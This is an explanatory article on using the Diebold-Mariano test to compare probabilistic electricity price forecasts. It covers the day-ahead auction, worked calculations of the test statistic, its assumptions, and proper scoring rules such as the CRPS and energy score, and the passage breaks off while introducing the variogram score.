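# The Diebold-Mariano Test for Comparing Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasts

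## Probabilistic electricity price forecasts and the question the test answers

The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test compares the accuracy of two sets of forecasts of the same quantity. A researcher scores both forecasters on every day of a test period, subtracts one score from the other each day, and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance could plausibly explain. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the test in 1991. Researchers who forecast electricity prices now use it routinely, often on every pair of forecasters in a study, and print the results as a square table.

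Many of these studies deal with probabilistic forecasts for the day-ahead market. A point forecast gives one number for tomorrow's price. A probabilistic forecast also gives the probability that the price will be higher or lower than that number.

### The day-ahead auction

In the day-ahead market, buyers and sellers submit bids for each delivery period of the following day. The exchange combines the bids into a supply curve and a demand curve for each period, and the clearing price is where the curves cross. Most such markets are uniform-price auctions. Every buyer who bid at or above the clearing price pays that price, and every seller who bid at or below it receives it (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022, *Forecasting Electricity Prices*). In Germany the auction clears at noon, according to *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026).

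In the day-ahead auction, bidding closes at the same moment for all 24 hours of the next day, and the auction then sets the 24 hourly prices simultaneously (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*). So a forecaster has to issue 24 forecasts at once, all based on the same information. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022) puts the cut-off for the German market at about 11:30 on the day before delivery. By then the forecaster knows today's prices, which yesterday's auction settled, and has the official forecasts of tomorrow's demand and renewable output. The latest closing prices for coal, gas and oil are yesterday's. The forecast horizon is 12 to 14 hours for the first hour of tomorrow and 36 to 38 hours for the last.

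A comparison is only fair if every forecaster has the same data cut-off. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of the British market, sets the cut-off at 09:20 for every model, including benchmarks, because apparent skill is sensitive to this choice. A forecaster with access to later data will look very good, and a significance test can't show that the later data is the reason.

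The shared information also tends to make the errors within a day correlated. If the wind forecast was badly off, the price forecasts for many hours will probably be off too, so 24 hourly errors provide much less evidence than 24 independent errors would. Electricity researchers therefore either combine a day's losses into one number before testing (the daily version of the test) or run a separate test for each delivery hour (the hour-by-hour version).

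Since autumn 2025, most of Europe has had 96 day-ahead electricity prices per day, one for each quarter-hour. EPEX SPOT (2025), an exchange that operates in Germany, France and several neighbouring countries, published the first quarter-hourly results on 30 September 2025, for delivery on 1 October. EPEX SPOT's *Successful Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC* (2025) confirms the same dates for the whole Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), in which a common algorithm clears the national markets together. The *SDAC 15-min MTU Information Package* (2025) specifies these quarter-hourly prices, though its timeline gives the earlier planned start of 11 June. Ireland was exempt for 2025, EPEX SPOT's launch excluded Great Britain and Switzerland, and most exchanges continued to offer hourly contracts alongside the quarter-hourly ones.

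The move from 24 to 96 prices a day in October 2025 has a limited effect on the DM test. A year of testing still has 365 days, so the daily version gains no observations, while the hour-by-hour version would become 96 separate tests instead of 24.

### Three forms of the same forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks that tomorrow's price between 18:00 and 19:00 will be somewhere around 80 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). Here is one invented forecast, written in the three usual forms:

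| Form | What the forecaster issues |
|---|---|
| Quantiles | 10% quantile: 61; median: 80; 90% quantile: 99 |
| Parametric distribution | Normal distribution, mean 80, standard deviation 15 |
| Simulated price paths | Thousands of possible evenings, such as 74 then 69, 88 then 85, or 61 then 58 for the two hours from 18:00 |

A quantile is a price together with the probability that the actual price will be below it. In the example, there is a 10% chance of a price below 61 and a 10% chance of one above 99, so the range from 61 to 99 is an 80% prediction interval. The British study uses eleven quantile levels between 5% and 95%. Other studies use all 99 percentiles, which come close to describing the whole distribution.

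The parametric form is more compact, since two numbers specify a normal distribution. The one in the table implies the same three quantiles as the row above it. But the parametric form requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. German prices are skewed and have heavier tails than a normal distribution allows, so Marcjasz and colleagues also tried Johnson's SU distribution, which has four parameters for location, scale, skewness and tail weight.

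Neither form describes how prices in different hours of the day depend on each other, which users sometimes need to know. Maciejowska and colleagues give the example of German renewable producers, who can lose part of their subsidy when the price stays negative for six hours in a row. If each of the six hours has a 30% chance of a negative price, the chance of losing subsidy is 30% when the prices always turn negative together, but only $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%, when they are independent. The hourly distributions are identical in the two cases, but simulated paths, each a complete day of prices, show the difference.

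Probabilistic forecasts of electricity prices became mainstream only in 2014, with the GEFCom2014 forecasting competition, according to Maciejowska and colleagues. They estimated in 2022 that no more than 15% of published articles dealt with intervals or distributions. In *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques*, O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025) still found that probabilistic forecasts had received far less attention than point forecasts.

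### The forecasters that recur

Many studies use the same few forecasting methods. Lebedev, Das and colleagues (2025) ran all of the following on German prices in *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models*.

LEAR, the LASSO-estimated autoregressive model, is the standard linear benchmark. It regresses each hour's price on recent prices, forecasts of demand and renewable output, and the day of the week. Lago and colleagues' version has 247 candidate inputs. The LASSO penalizes the size of their coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero.

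LEAR on its own yields only a point forecast, so researchers attach something to it that supplies the spread:

- Quantile regression averaging (QRA) takes several point forecasts, here from LEAR models trained on histories of different lengths, and fits a separate weighted combination of them for each quantile. Teams using variants of it took the top two places in the price track of GEFCom2014.
- GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity) is a model of the variance. It widens the forecast distribution after turbulent days and narrows it after calm ones.
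- Conformal prediction collects the sizes of past errors on days outside the training data and places the quantiles at corresponding distances above and below the point forecast. It works on top of any forecaster, neural networks included.

The distributional deep neural network (DDNN) needs no such addition because it directly outputs the parameters of a price distribution for every hour. A single network can be overconfident, and forecasters commonly address this in two ways. One is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and mix their distributions into one. The other is Monte Carlo dropout, in which they run a single network repeatedly, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time, and mix the resulting distributions.

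The simplest forecasts are naive benchmarks. The one in *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) uses the previous day's price for Tuesday to Friday and the price from a week earlier for Saturday, Sunday and Monday. Lebedev and colleagues use historical simulation to make a similar rule probabilistic, fitting a normal distribution to the rule's past errors.

### Why the lower score may be luck

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, introduces the problem with two sets of forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Over some period, the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds one of 1.92. But even if the two sources were equally good in the long run, one of them would have the lower error in any particular period, so the result doesn't show whether the survey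 is, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky".

The two averages are not enough to settle this. Suppose the same gap of 0.12 came from 100 forecasts. The survey's squared error might have been lower by roughly 0.12 nearly every time, which would be quite convincing. But the two might also have tied 99 times, with the survey's squared error lower by 12 on the remaining occasion. Its apparent superiority would then depend on a single event that might easily have gone the other way.

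Electricity prices are prone to the second pattern. Lebedev and colleagues tested their forecasters on the year to 30 November 2024. That November, a spell of little wind and sun pushed the German price above 800 euros per MWh. A few such hours can weigh heavily in an annual average. Their loss was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores a whole forecast distribution, and lower is better. LEAR with GARCH averaged 4.662, LEAR with conformal prediction 4.666 and LEAR with QRA 4.670. The best and worst of these differ by less than 0.2%, which is too small a difference to rank them safely. The better of two naive benchmarks scored 9.634, and luck is a much less plausible explanation for that gap.

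Luck has a larger effect on the results when the test period is short. Lago and colleagues found that many studies used just four weeks of data, one from each season. Such a sample can miss rare situations, like several power plants being under maintenance at once, and it lets researchers choose weeks in which their preferred method does well. They recommend using at least a year of data. This reduces the effect of luck, but a year is still only one sample of the weather, outages and bids that could have occurred.

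### Equal expected loss, and what a p-value says about it

The null hypothesis of the DM test, the default claim that the data may contradict, is that the two forecasters have equal expected loss. Expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and the average loss over the test period estimates it. *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) states the hypothesis in this form for the CRPS and for the energy score, a loss for all the prices of a day jointly. Two forecasters can satisfy the hypothesis even if their forecasts differ every day, as long as their losses are equal on average.

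The researcher computes the DM statistic by dividing the average daily loss differential (the loss of forecaster A minus the loss of forecaster B) by its estimated standard error, then uses the statistic to compute a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. With a p-value of 0.03, forecasters with equal expected loss would produce a gap at least this large in about 3 out of 100 test periods.

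Researchers usually fix a significance level in advance, most often 5%. If the p-value falls below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant. The level is also the rate of false alarms, so when two forecasters are equal, a test at the 5% level will show a significant difference about one time in twenty.

It is easy to read too much into a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out the American Statistical Association's position on how to interpret one. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the forecasters are equal. It also does not measure the size of the difference, since a tiny advantage will produce a small p-value if the test period is long enough. A large p-value is not evidence that two forecasters are equally good, because the data may be too noisy to separate them.

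The p-value also depends on which differences count as extreme. A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction (*How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*), while a one-sided test counts them in only one. For example, if the null hypothesis of a one-sided test is that A's expected loss is no higher than B's, rejecting it means that B's forecasts are significantly more accurate. Lago and colleagues find it more informative to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) does the same for every pair of models.

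Choosing a one-sided or a two-sided test can change the conclusion. When the null hypothesis holds, the DM statistic has a roughly symmetric distribution around zero, so the two one-sided p-values add up to one and the two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of them. If the one-sided test in B's favour gives 0.03, the test in A's favour gives 0.97 and the two-sided test gives 0.06. At the 5% level, the one-sided test then finds B significantly better, while the two-sided test finds no significant difference. Someone who runs both one-sided tests at 5% has a 10% chance of finding a significant difference between two equal forecasters.

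### From a discussion paper to a routine check

Diebold and Mariano wrote *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* in the summer of 1991, while Diebold was visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which issued it as a discussion paper that September. According to the abstract (Diebold and Mariano, 1991), the test was new in requiring so few assumptions. The loss did not have to be the squared error, or even symmetric, and the forecast errors could be non-normal, biased, and correlated both over time and with each other. Because the test allowed other losses, electricity researchers could later use it on forecasts of whole distributions.

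*Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay. By Diebold's account, the referee wrote a quarter of a page, mostly wondering why the question should interest anybody. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and by August 2012 it had more than 3,000 citations on Google Scholar.

Electricity price forecasters were slow to adopt the DM test. The earliest hour-by-hour application that Maciejowska and colleagues list dates from 2013, and they credit the daily version to a 2018 paper by Florian Ziel and Rafał Weron. As late as 2020, Lago and colleagues complained that most publications compared average errors without testing for significance. They added the DM test to epftoolbox, a free Python library that also contains benchmark forecasting models and five market datasets. In 2022, Maciejowska and colleagues wrote that researchers "usually" assess differences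 in accuracy with the DM test or a generalisation of it, the Giacomini-White test. The 2026 comparison of variable selection procedures calls the DM test "commonly employed" in the field.

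## How the test statistic is computed and what its sign means

The calculation starts from two columns of losses, one per forecaster, covering the same days. In the daily version, each entry is the loss for a whole day, for instance the CRPS averaged over its 24 hours. The test needs only these losses, so the researcher doesn't have to know how the forecasts were made. Diebold counts this as a strength, because the forecasts can come from a survey, a market price, an expert or a vendor's secret model.

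### A ten-day example

Here are invented losses for two forecasters over ten days, in EUR/MWh:

| Day | Loss of A | Loss of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.3 | -1.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.7 | -0.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 8.5 | -2.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | -0.5 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | -1.1 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | -0.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 4.6 | -0.8 |
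| Mean | 4.0 | 4.6 | -0.6 |

The last column is the loss differential, $d_t = L^A_t - L^B_t$. Its mean is $\bar d = -0.6$, so A's loss was on average 0.6 EUR/MWh lower than B's.

Next comes the standard error, which says how much that mean would typically vary from one ten-day sample to another. The squared deviations of the ten differentials from -0.6 add up to 6.0, so their variance is 6.0/10 = 0.6. If the differentials on different days are uncorrelated, the variance of their mean is the variance of a single day divided by the number of days, here 0.6/10 = 0.06. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.245. (Correlated days call for a standard error that is robust to autocorrelation, but the rest of the calculation stays the same.) The DM statistic is the ratio of the two:

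$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d)} = \frac{-0.6}{0.245} = -2.45$$

The mean gap is therefore about two and a half standard errors below zero. If the forecasters have equal expected loss and the test period is long, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside the range from -1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The two-sided p-value for -2.45 is 0.014, so the test rejects equal expected loss at the 5% level.

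Ten days are too few for this approximation. An ordinary t-test, which divides the sum of squares by 9 instead of 10 and allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variance, gives a statistic of -2.32 and a p-value of 0.045, three times the p-value from the normal approximation. The t-test's p-value is exact only if the differentials are themselves normal. Diebold and Mariano (1995) also proposed exact tests for small samples in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, the published version of their paper. With a year of daily losses, the choice between the normal and the t distribution makes almost no difference.

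Subtracting the losses day by day removes most of the movement they share. Day 4 was hard for both forecasters, and their losses generally rise and fall together (the correlation is 0.83). Treating the two columns as independent samples would mean adding their variances, 1.22 and 1.92, which gives a standard error of 0.56. The same gap of -0.6 would then give a statistic of only -1.07, which is far from significant. Two average losses and their separate standard deviations are therefore not enough to calculate a DM statistic, which requires the daily differentials or at least the correlation between the losses.

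### What the sign means

The standard error is always positive, so the DM statistic has the same sign as the mean loss differential. If the differential is A's loss minus B's, and lower loss is better, a negative statistic means that A had the lower average loss and a positive statistic means that B did. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) states that when a two-sided test rejects the null hypothesis for probabilistic forecasts under any proper scoring rule, a negative statistic favours the first forecast and a positive one favours the second.

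Subtracting in the other order turns the ten differentials into 1.2, -0.4, 0.8 and so on. The mean becomes 0.6, the variance is still 0.6, and the statistic is +2.45. The two-sided p-value stays at 0.014, and A is still the better forecaster.

Both orders occur in the literature. Lago and colleagues subtract B from A, as here. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, takes the benchmark's loss minus the model's, so that a positive number is a gain for the model. A score for which higher is better would also flip the sign. If a study prints average losses beside its statistics, a reader can settle the matter by checking one pair. (Tables of many pairs add the complication of rows and columns.)

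One-sided tests also depend on the order of subtraction. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) sets out the two rejection rules. At the 5% level, a statistic of 1.645 or more rejects the hypothesis that the first forecast is at least as good as the second, and a statistic of -1.645 or less rejects the hypothesis that the second is at least as good as the first. In the example, -2.45 rejects the second hypothesis with a one-sided p-value of 0.007, while the p-value for the first hypothesis is 0.993. If the order of subtraction changes but the hypotheses keep their old labels, the two p-values are swapped and the worse forecaster appears to be the better one.

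### The assumption behind the normal distribution

The test makes no assumption about how prices behave or how the forecasters work. It does make one about the loss differential, which Diebold writes as three conditions:

$$E(d_t) = \mu, \qquad \text{cov}(d_t, d_{t-\tau}) = \gamma(\tau), \qquad 0 < \text{var}(d_t) < \infty$$

The first two must hold for every day $t$. A series that meets the conditions is covariance stationary.

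Under the first condition, the expected gap is $\mu$ throughout the test period. The null hypothesis is $\mu = 0$. If A were better by 1 EUR/MWh in the first half of the year and worse by 1 in the second, the average gap over the year would be near zero, but it wouldn't describe either half.

The second condition allows the differentials of nearby days to be correlated, as long as the covariance depends only on how many days apart they are, not on the date. This lets the researcher estimate the standard error from a single test period, since every pair of days the same distance apart can be used to estimate the same covariance.

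The third condition excludes differentials without a finite variance and differentials that never vary. The second case occurs in *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Grothe, Kächele and Krüger, 2022), which compares simulated price paths that keep the dependence between hours with paths that ignore it. Both use the same distribution for each individual hour, so their CRPS is identical every day, the differential is always zero, and the DM statistic would be 0/0. The paper leaves those cells of its results blank.

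The test statistic is approximately normal under the null hypothesis because of the central limit theorem. The mean of many terms is approximately normal even if the individual terms are not, as long as no small group of terms dominates and the dependence between terms fades as they get further apart. Daily loss differentials can therefore be skewed and have many outliers, although the approximation then needs more days to become accurate. Under the null hypothesis, the mean loss differential has an expected value of zero, and dividing it by its standard error gives it a variance of one. The estimated standard error can replace the true one because the two are nearly equal when the test period is long.

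Diebold presents the three conditions as sufficient, while *Forecaster's Dilemma* requires "standard regularity conditions". The difference is small, but the three conditions alone don't quite guarantee the result. Suppose a coin toss before the test gives A an advantage or disadvantage of 1 EUR/MWh that persists every day, with some daily noise. Viewed from before the toss, this differential satisfies all three conditions with $\mu = 0$, but its average settles near 1 or -1, however long the test. The requirement that dependence must fade rules this case out. Lago and colleagues, however, point out that covariance stationarity may not be strictly necessary.

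Since the assumption concerns only the differential, the losses themselves can wander. Diebold gives the case of two losses that share a drifting component $x_t$:

$$L^A_t = x_t + \varepsilon^A_t, \qquad L^B_t = x_t + \varepsilon^B_t$$

Neither loss is stationary, but subtracting one from the other cancels $x_t$ and leaves $\varepsilon^A_t - \varepsilon^B_t$, which is stationary. In an electricity market, $x_t$ might be a long rise in volatility that adds the same amount to both losses. If the rise adds more to one loss than to the other, some of it remains in the differential. Whether it is reasonable to assume a stationary differential for electricity prices depends partly on how evenly such changes affect the two forecasts.

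### The test as a regression

The same statistic comes out of a regression with no explanatory variables, only a constant:

$$d_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$$

The least-squares estimate of $\mu$ is the sample mean, which is -0.6 for the ten days, and the residuals are the deviations from it. The t-statistic of the constant is the DM statistic. Standard software will report -2.32 by default because it divides the sum of squared residuals by 9 instead of 10, while the basic heteroskedasticity-robust standard error reproduces -2.45 exactly. Over 365 days, the two values would differ by about 0.1%.

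The regression form is convenient because statistical packages already offer autocorrelation-robust standard errors for it. Diebold suggests extending it with variables that might explain when one forecaster does better, such as the phase of the business cycle. An electricity researcher could add an indicator for weekends. The constant would then estimate the expected loss differential on weekdays, and the weekend coefficient would estimate how much it changes at weekends. The Giacomini-White test has the same form. Lago and colleagues write it as a regression of today's loss differential on a constant and earlier differentials, to test whether these help predict which forecaster will do better tomorrow. The test could reject equal conditional predictive ability even if the two forecasters had equal losses on average.

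### Evidence and the size of the gain

When the differentials are uncorrelated, the formula becomes

$$DM = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{s}$$

where $T$ is the number of days and $s$ is the standard deviation of the daily differentials. Goulet Coulombe points out that the fraction is the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's average excess return by the volatility of that return. Here the "return" is the reduction in loss from using one forecaster instead of the other. A large statistic can therefore come from a large average gain, a steady one or a long test.

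Suppose the ten-day pattern repeated until the test covered 40 days. The mean and standard deviation would stay the same, but the statistic would double to -4.90 (still treating the days as uncorrelated). A's advantage would still be 0.6 EUR/MWh, with more evidence that it isn't zero.

The length of the test period also limits how small a gap the test can detect. With 365 days, the statistic passes 1.96 only if the mean gap is at least $1.96/\sqrt{365}$, or about 10%, of the standard deviation of the daily differentials. A gap of 5% would need more than 1,500 days, or about four years. So a test on one year of data, the minimum Lago and colleagues recommend, can easily miss a real but small advantage.

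A larger advantage on one day can even weaken the evidence that A is better. If A led by 12.0 instead of 2.0 on day 4 of the example, as might happen in a price spike, its average advantage would grow from 0.6 to 1.6 EUR/MWh, but the variance would rise from 0.6 to 12.4. The statistic would move closer to zero, from -2.45 to -1.44, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.15. This makes sense for a test about expected loss, because most of A's advantage would come from a single day. But a user who mainly fears bad days may find it odd that a very good day for A weakens the evidence in its favor.

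Goulet Coulombe similarly objects that the DM statistic treats upside and downside deviations alike, and proposes reporting other ratios beside it. One is the Sortino ratio, which divides the average gain by the typical size of the shortfalls (their root mean square, counting days without a shortfall as zero). It rises from 2.4 to 6.5 when A's lead on day 4 grows, because A's three losing days are unchanged. But the Sortino ratio only describes what happened in the test period and doesn't test whether luck could explain it.

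Units have no effect on the DM statistic. Multiplying both losses by the same positive constant multiplies the mean and the standard error by that constant, so it cancels. Lebedev and colleagues follow the common practice of leaving out the factor of 2 that turns the average pinball loss into the CRPS, so their scores are half of what the full definition gives, but their DM statistics are unaffected. Adding up a day's 24 losses instead of averaging them, or switching from euros to cents, also leaves the statistic unchanged. The constant must be the same for both forecasters and on every day. Dividing each day's losses by that day's average price, for example, would weight the days differently and produce a different test.

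All this makes it risky to read the statistic as a measure of how much better a forecaster is. Lebedev and colleagues write that its absolute value "quantifies the strength of the advantage" and that values near zero "indicate practical equivalence", but neither claim follows. Like a large p-value, a statistic near zero may only mean that the data are too noisy. In their own results, the plain DDNN has an average CRPS of 6.392 and the version with 30 Monte Carlo dropout passes has 5.897, which is almost 8% lower. An improvement of that size may well be worth having, yet they find no significant difference at the 5% level, though their p-values are averages over many training runs, which makes this result harder to interpret.

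### Recovering a confidence interval

A published statistic and the two average losses are enough to recover the missing information about size. Since the statistic is the mean gap divided by its standard error, the standard error is the mean gap divided by the statistic:

$$\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d) = \frac{\bar d}{DM}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } \bar d \pm 1.96\,\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d)$$

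For the ten days, the standard error is -0.6/-2.45 = 0.245, and the interval for the expected gap runs from -1.08 to -0.12 EUR/MWh. A's true advantage could plausibly be nearly twice the observed 0.6, or only a fifth of it. In general, the interval extends $1.96/|DM|$ times the observed gap to either side. It therefore runs from zero to twice the gap when $|DM|$ is 1.96, which is only just significant, and extends about 20% of the gap to either side when $|DM|$ is 10.

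Some studies print only p-values, but a two-sided p-value also determines the absolute value of the statistic. Grothe and colleagues built probabilistic forecasts out of LEAR's past errors for five markets. In one variant they first filtered the errors through a time series model of their mean and variance (A below), and in another they used the raw errors (B). They tested the difference in CRPS over 728 days in each market, with the null hypothesis of equality and an ordinary standard error that assumes uncorrelated days. Their average scores and p-values for four markets are in the first columns, and the rest follows from them:

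| Market | CRPS of A | CRPS of B | A minus B | p-value | Implied DM | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.297 | 3.266 | 0.031 | 0.133 | 1.50 | 0.021 | -0.009 to 0.071 |
| France | 3.307 | 3.243 | 0.064 | 0.119 | 1.56 | 0.041 | -0.016 to 0.144 |
| Belgium | 5.503 | 5.311 | 0.192 | 0.001 | 3.29 | 0.058 | 0.078 to 0.306 |
| PJM (eastern US) | 2.394 | 2.436 | -0.042 | 0.047 | -1.99 | 0.021 | -0.083 to -0.001 |

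The German and French p-values are almost the same, and neither is significant. But the German interval excludes an advantage of more than about 2% of the average loss for raw errors, whereas the French interval includes advantages of more than 4%. The German result is therefore more informative about whether the choice of variant matters.

A larger improvement can have weaker statistical evidence. The better variant lowered the CRPS by 1.9% in France and by 1.7% in PJM, but only the PJM improvement is significant, because the daily differentials varied less there. Even in PJM, the interval almost reaches zero.

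For the fifth market, Nord Pool, the published p-value is only "<0.001", so the statistic must exceed 3.29 in absolute value, which puts an upper limit on the standard error. With average scores of 1.571 for A and 1.626 for B, the 95% interval for the difference (A minus B) lies within -0.088 to -0.022.

These reconstructions require the average losses and the test to use the same days and the same scaling. Rounding can also make them inaccurate when the gap is small. If two published averages differ by 0.002 and each is rounded to three decimals, the true gap could be from 0.001 to 0.003, so the recovered standard error could be off by up to half its value.

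## Choosing the loss function

The DM test accepts almost any loss, so a bad choice won't show up in the statistic. A result that "A is better than B" means only that A is better by the chosen loss. For a probabilistic forecast, the loss has to compare a whole distribution with a single observed price. Some natural-looking losses reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe.

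### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that there is a 30% chance of a negative price at 13:00 tomorrow. The loss is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the price is negative and 0 if it isn't. If the forecaster states 30%, the loss is 0.7 with probability 0.3 and 0.3 with probability 0.7, so the expected loss is 0.42. If they state 0%, the loss is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.30. This loss function therefore rewards the forecaster for stating a lower probability than they believe.

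Squaring the difference, which gives the Brier score, removes this incentive. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for the honest forecast and still 0.30 for the dishonest one, and no stated probability gives an expected loss below 0.21.

A proper scoring rule is a loss that never gives a reason to lie. If the price $Y$ has the true distribution $G$, the loss $S$ is proper if

$$E\,S(G, Y) \le E\,S(F, Y)$$

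for every forecast distribution $F$. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952. They treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way. The definition concerns expected loss, which means that a wrong forecast can still beat the true distribution on a particular day.

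If the loss function is improper, the DM test can significantly favour the worse forecaster. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares several invented forecasters, including HighInfoHannah, who has the most information and uses it correctly, and PessimisticPenny, who has the same information but misstates the probabilities. Penny had the lowest average loss under the linear score, which is improper, and every pairwise difference was significant at the 5% level in a version of the DM test. Hannah ranked first under the CRPS and the log score, which are both strictly proper.

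Many studies report skill scores, which express a forecaster's average loss relative to that of a benchmark. According to Gneiting and Raftery, skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying loss is proper. It is therefore safer to run the DM test on the original losses and use skill scores only for description.

### Pinball loss and the CRPS

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If the forecast for the quantile at level $q$ is $x$ and the price turns out to be $y$, the loss is

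$$PL_q(x, y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y - x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-q)\,(x - y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

At the 90% level, the pinball loss is 9 when the price is 10 EUR/MWh above the forecast quantile and 1 when it is 10 EUR/MWh below. This asymmetry makes the loss proper for the quantile. Raising the forecast $x$ for level $q$ by 1 EUR/MWh reduces the loss by $q$ if the price is above $x$ and increases it by $1-q$ if the price is below. On average, the two effects balance when $x$ is the true quantile, so that the price has probability $q$ of being below it.

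Take the forecast from the first section, a normal distribution with mean 80 and standard deviation 15. Its pinball losses for two possible prices are:

| Level | Forecast quantile | Loss if the price is 70 | Loss if the price is 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 80 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 99 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| Average, doubled | | 5.9 | 19.9 |

Averaging over every level from 0 to 1, instead of just three, and doubling the result gives the CRPS:

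$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 PL_q\big(F^{-1}(q), y\big)\,dq = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the price is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual price $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The integral on the right therefore adds up the Brier scores for all price thresholds. The CRPS is strictly proper and has the same unit as the price. For a point forecast, it equals the absolute error.

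For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ there is an exact formula, which Schlegel (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules*, uses to demonstrate the DM test:

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal. The formula gives 6.1 for a price of 70 and 21.8 for a price of 110, so the three quantiles in the table already came fairly close.

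Most electricity studies approximate the integral with the 99 percentiles. For the price of 110, this gives 22.0, which is about 1% too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from dividing the sum by 99 instead of 100, which affects every forecaster alike. A more serious limitation is that the grid stops at the 1% and 99% quantiles. Two forecasts with the same percentiles get the same score, even if only one allows for a price of 1,000 EUR/MWh.

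Papers also differ on whether to include the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the DM statistic. *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) includes it, while *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024) leaves it out.

### The log score

The log score, also called the logarithmic score or ignorance, is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the actual price:

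$$\text{LogS}(f, y) = -\ln f(y)$$

Like the CRPS, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it depends only on the density at the price that occurred, so it gives no credit for placing a lot of probability nearby. The CRPS does, because a forecast that narrowly misses the price is wrong at only a few price thresholds.

The log score is very good at detecting overconfidence because the loss grows without limit as the density at the actual price approaches zero. One price that the forecaster treated as practically impossible can outweigh a year of good forecasts. A risk manager may want such a forecaster to fail the comparison, but someone interested in ordinary days may find that the result depends mostly on a few outliers.

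There is also a practical obstacle. Quantile forecasts and simulated price paths don't come with a density, so the researcher has to construct one, and the log score then partly judges the construction. This is one reason why the CRPS is more common in electricity studies. (Changing the unit from euros to cents adds the same constant to every log score, so it cancels out of the loss differential.)

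### The energy score and dependence between hours

A day has many prices, and the CRPS scores each of them separately. Averaging the hourly CRPS values into a daily loss does not change this: the average contains no information about whether the forecaster expected high prices to occur together. The energy score does contain it, because it treats the day's prices as one vector $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\text{ES}(F, \mathbf{y}) = E\,\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{y} \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}' \rVert$$

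Here $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, each a complete day of prices, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance. The first term is the average distance between a simulated day and the actual one. The second term adjusts for the forecast's spread; without it, overconfident forecasts would score too well. For a single price, the formula gives the CRPS.

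Suppose the prices in two neighbouring hours are either both 40 or both 80, with equal probability. Forecaster A knows this. Forecaster B also expects 40 or 80 in each hour with equal probability, but thinks the hours are independent and so gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. Both forecasters have a CRPS of 10 in each hour, whichever prices occur. The energy score is 14.1 for A and 17.1 for B.

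That is a fairly small reward for knowing that two prices always move together. The energy score depends mainly on the forecasts for the individual hours and reacts only weakly to errors in the dependence between them. The variogram score reacts more strongly. It takes each pair of hours and compares the actual price difference with the difference the forecaster expected:

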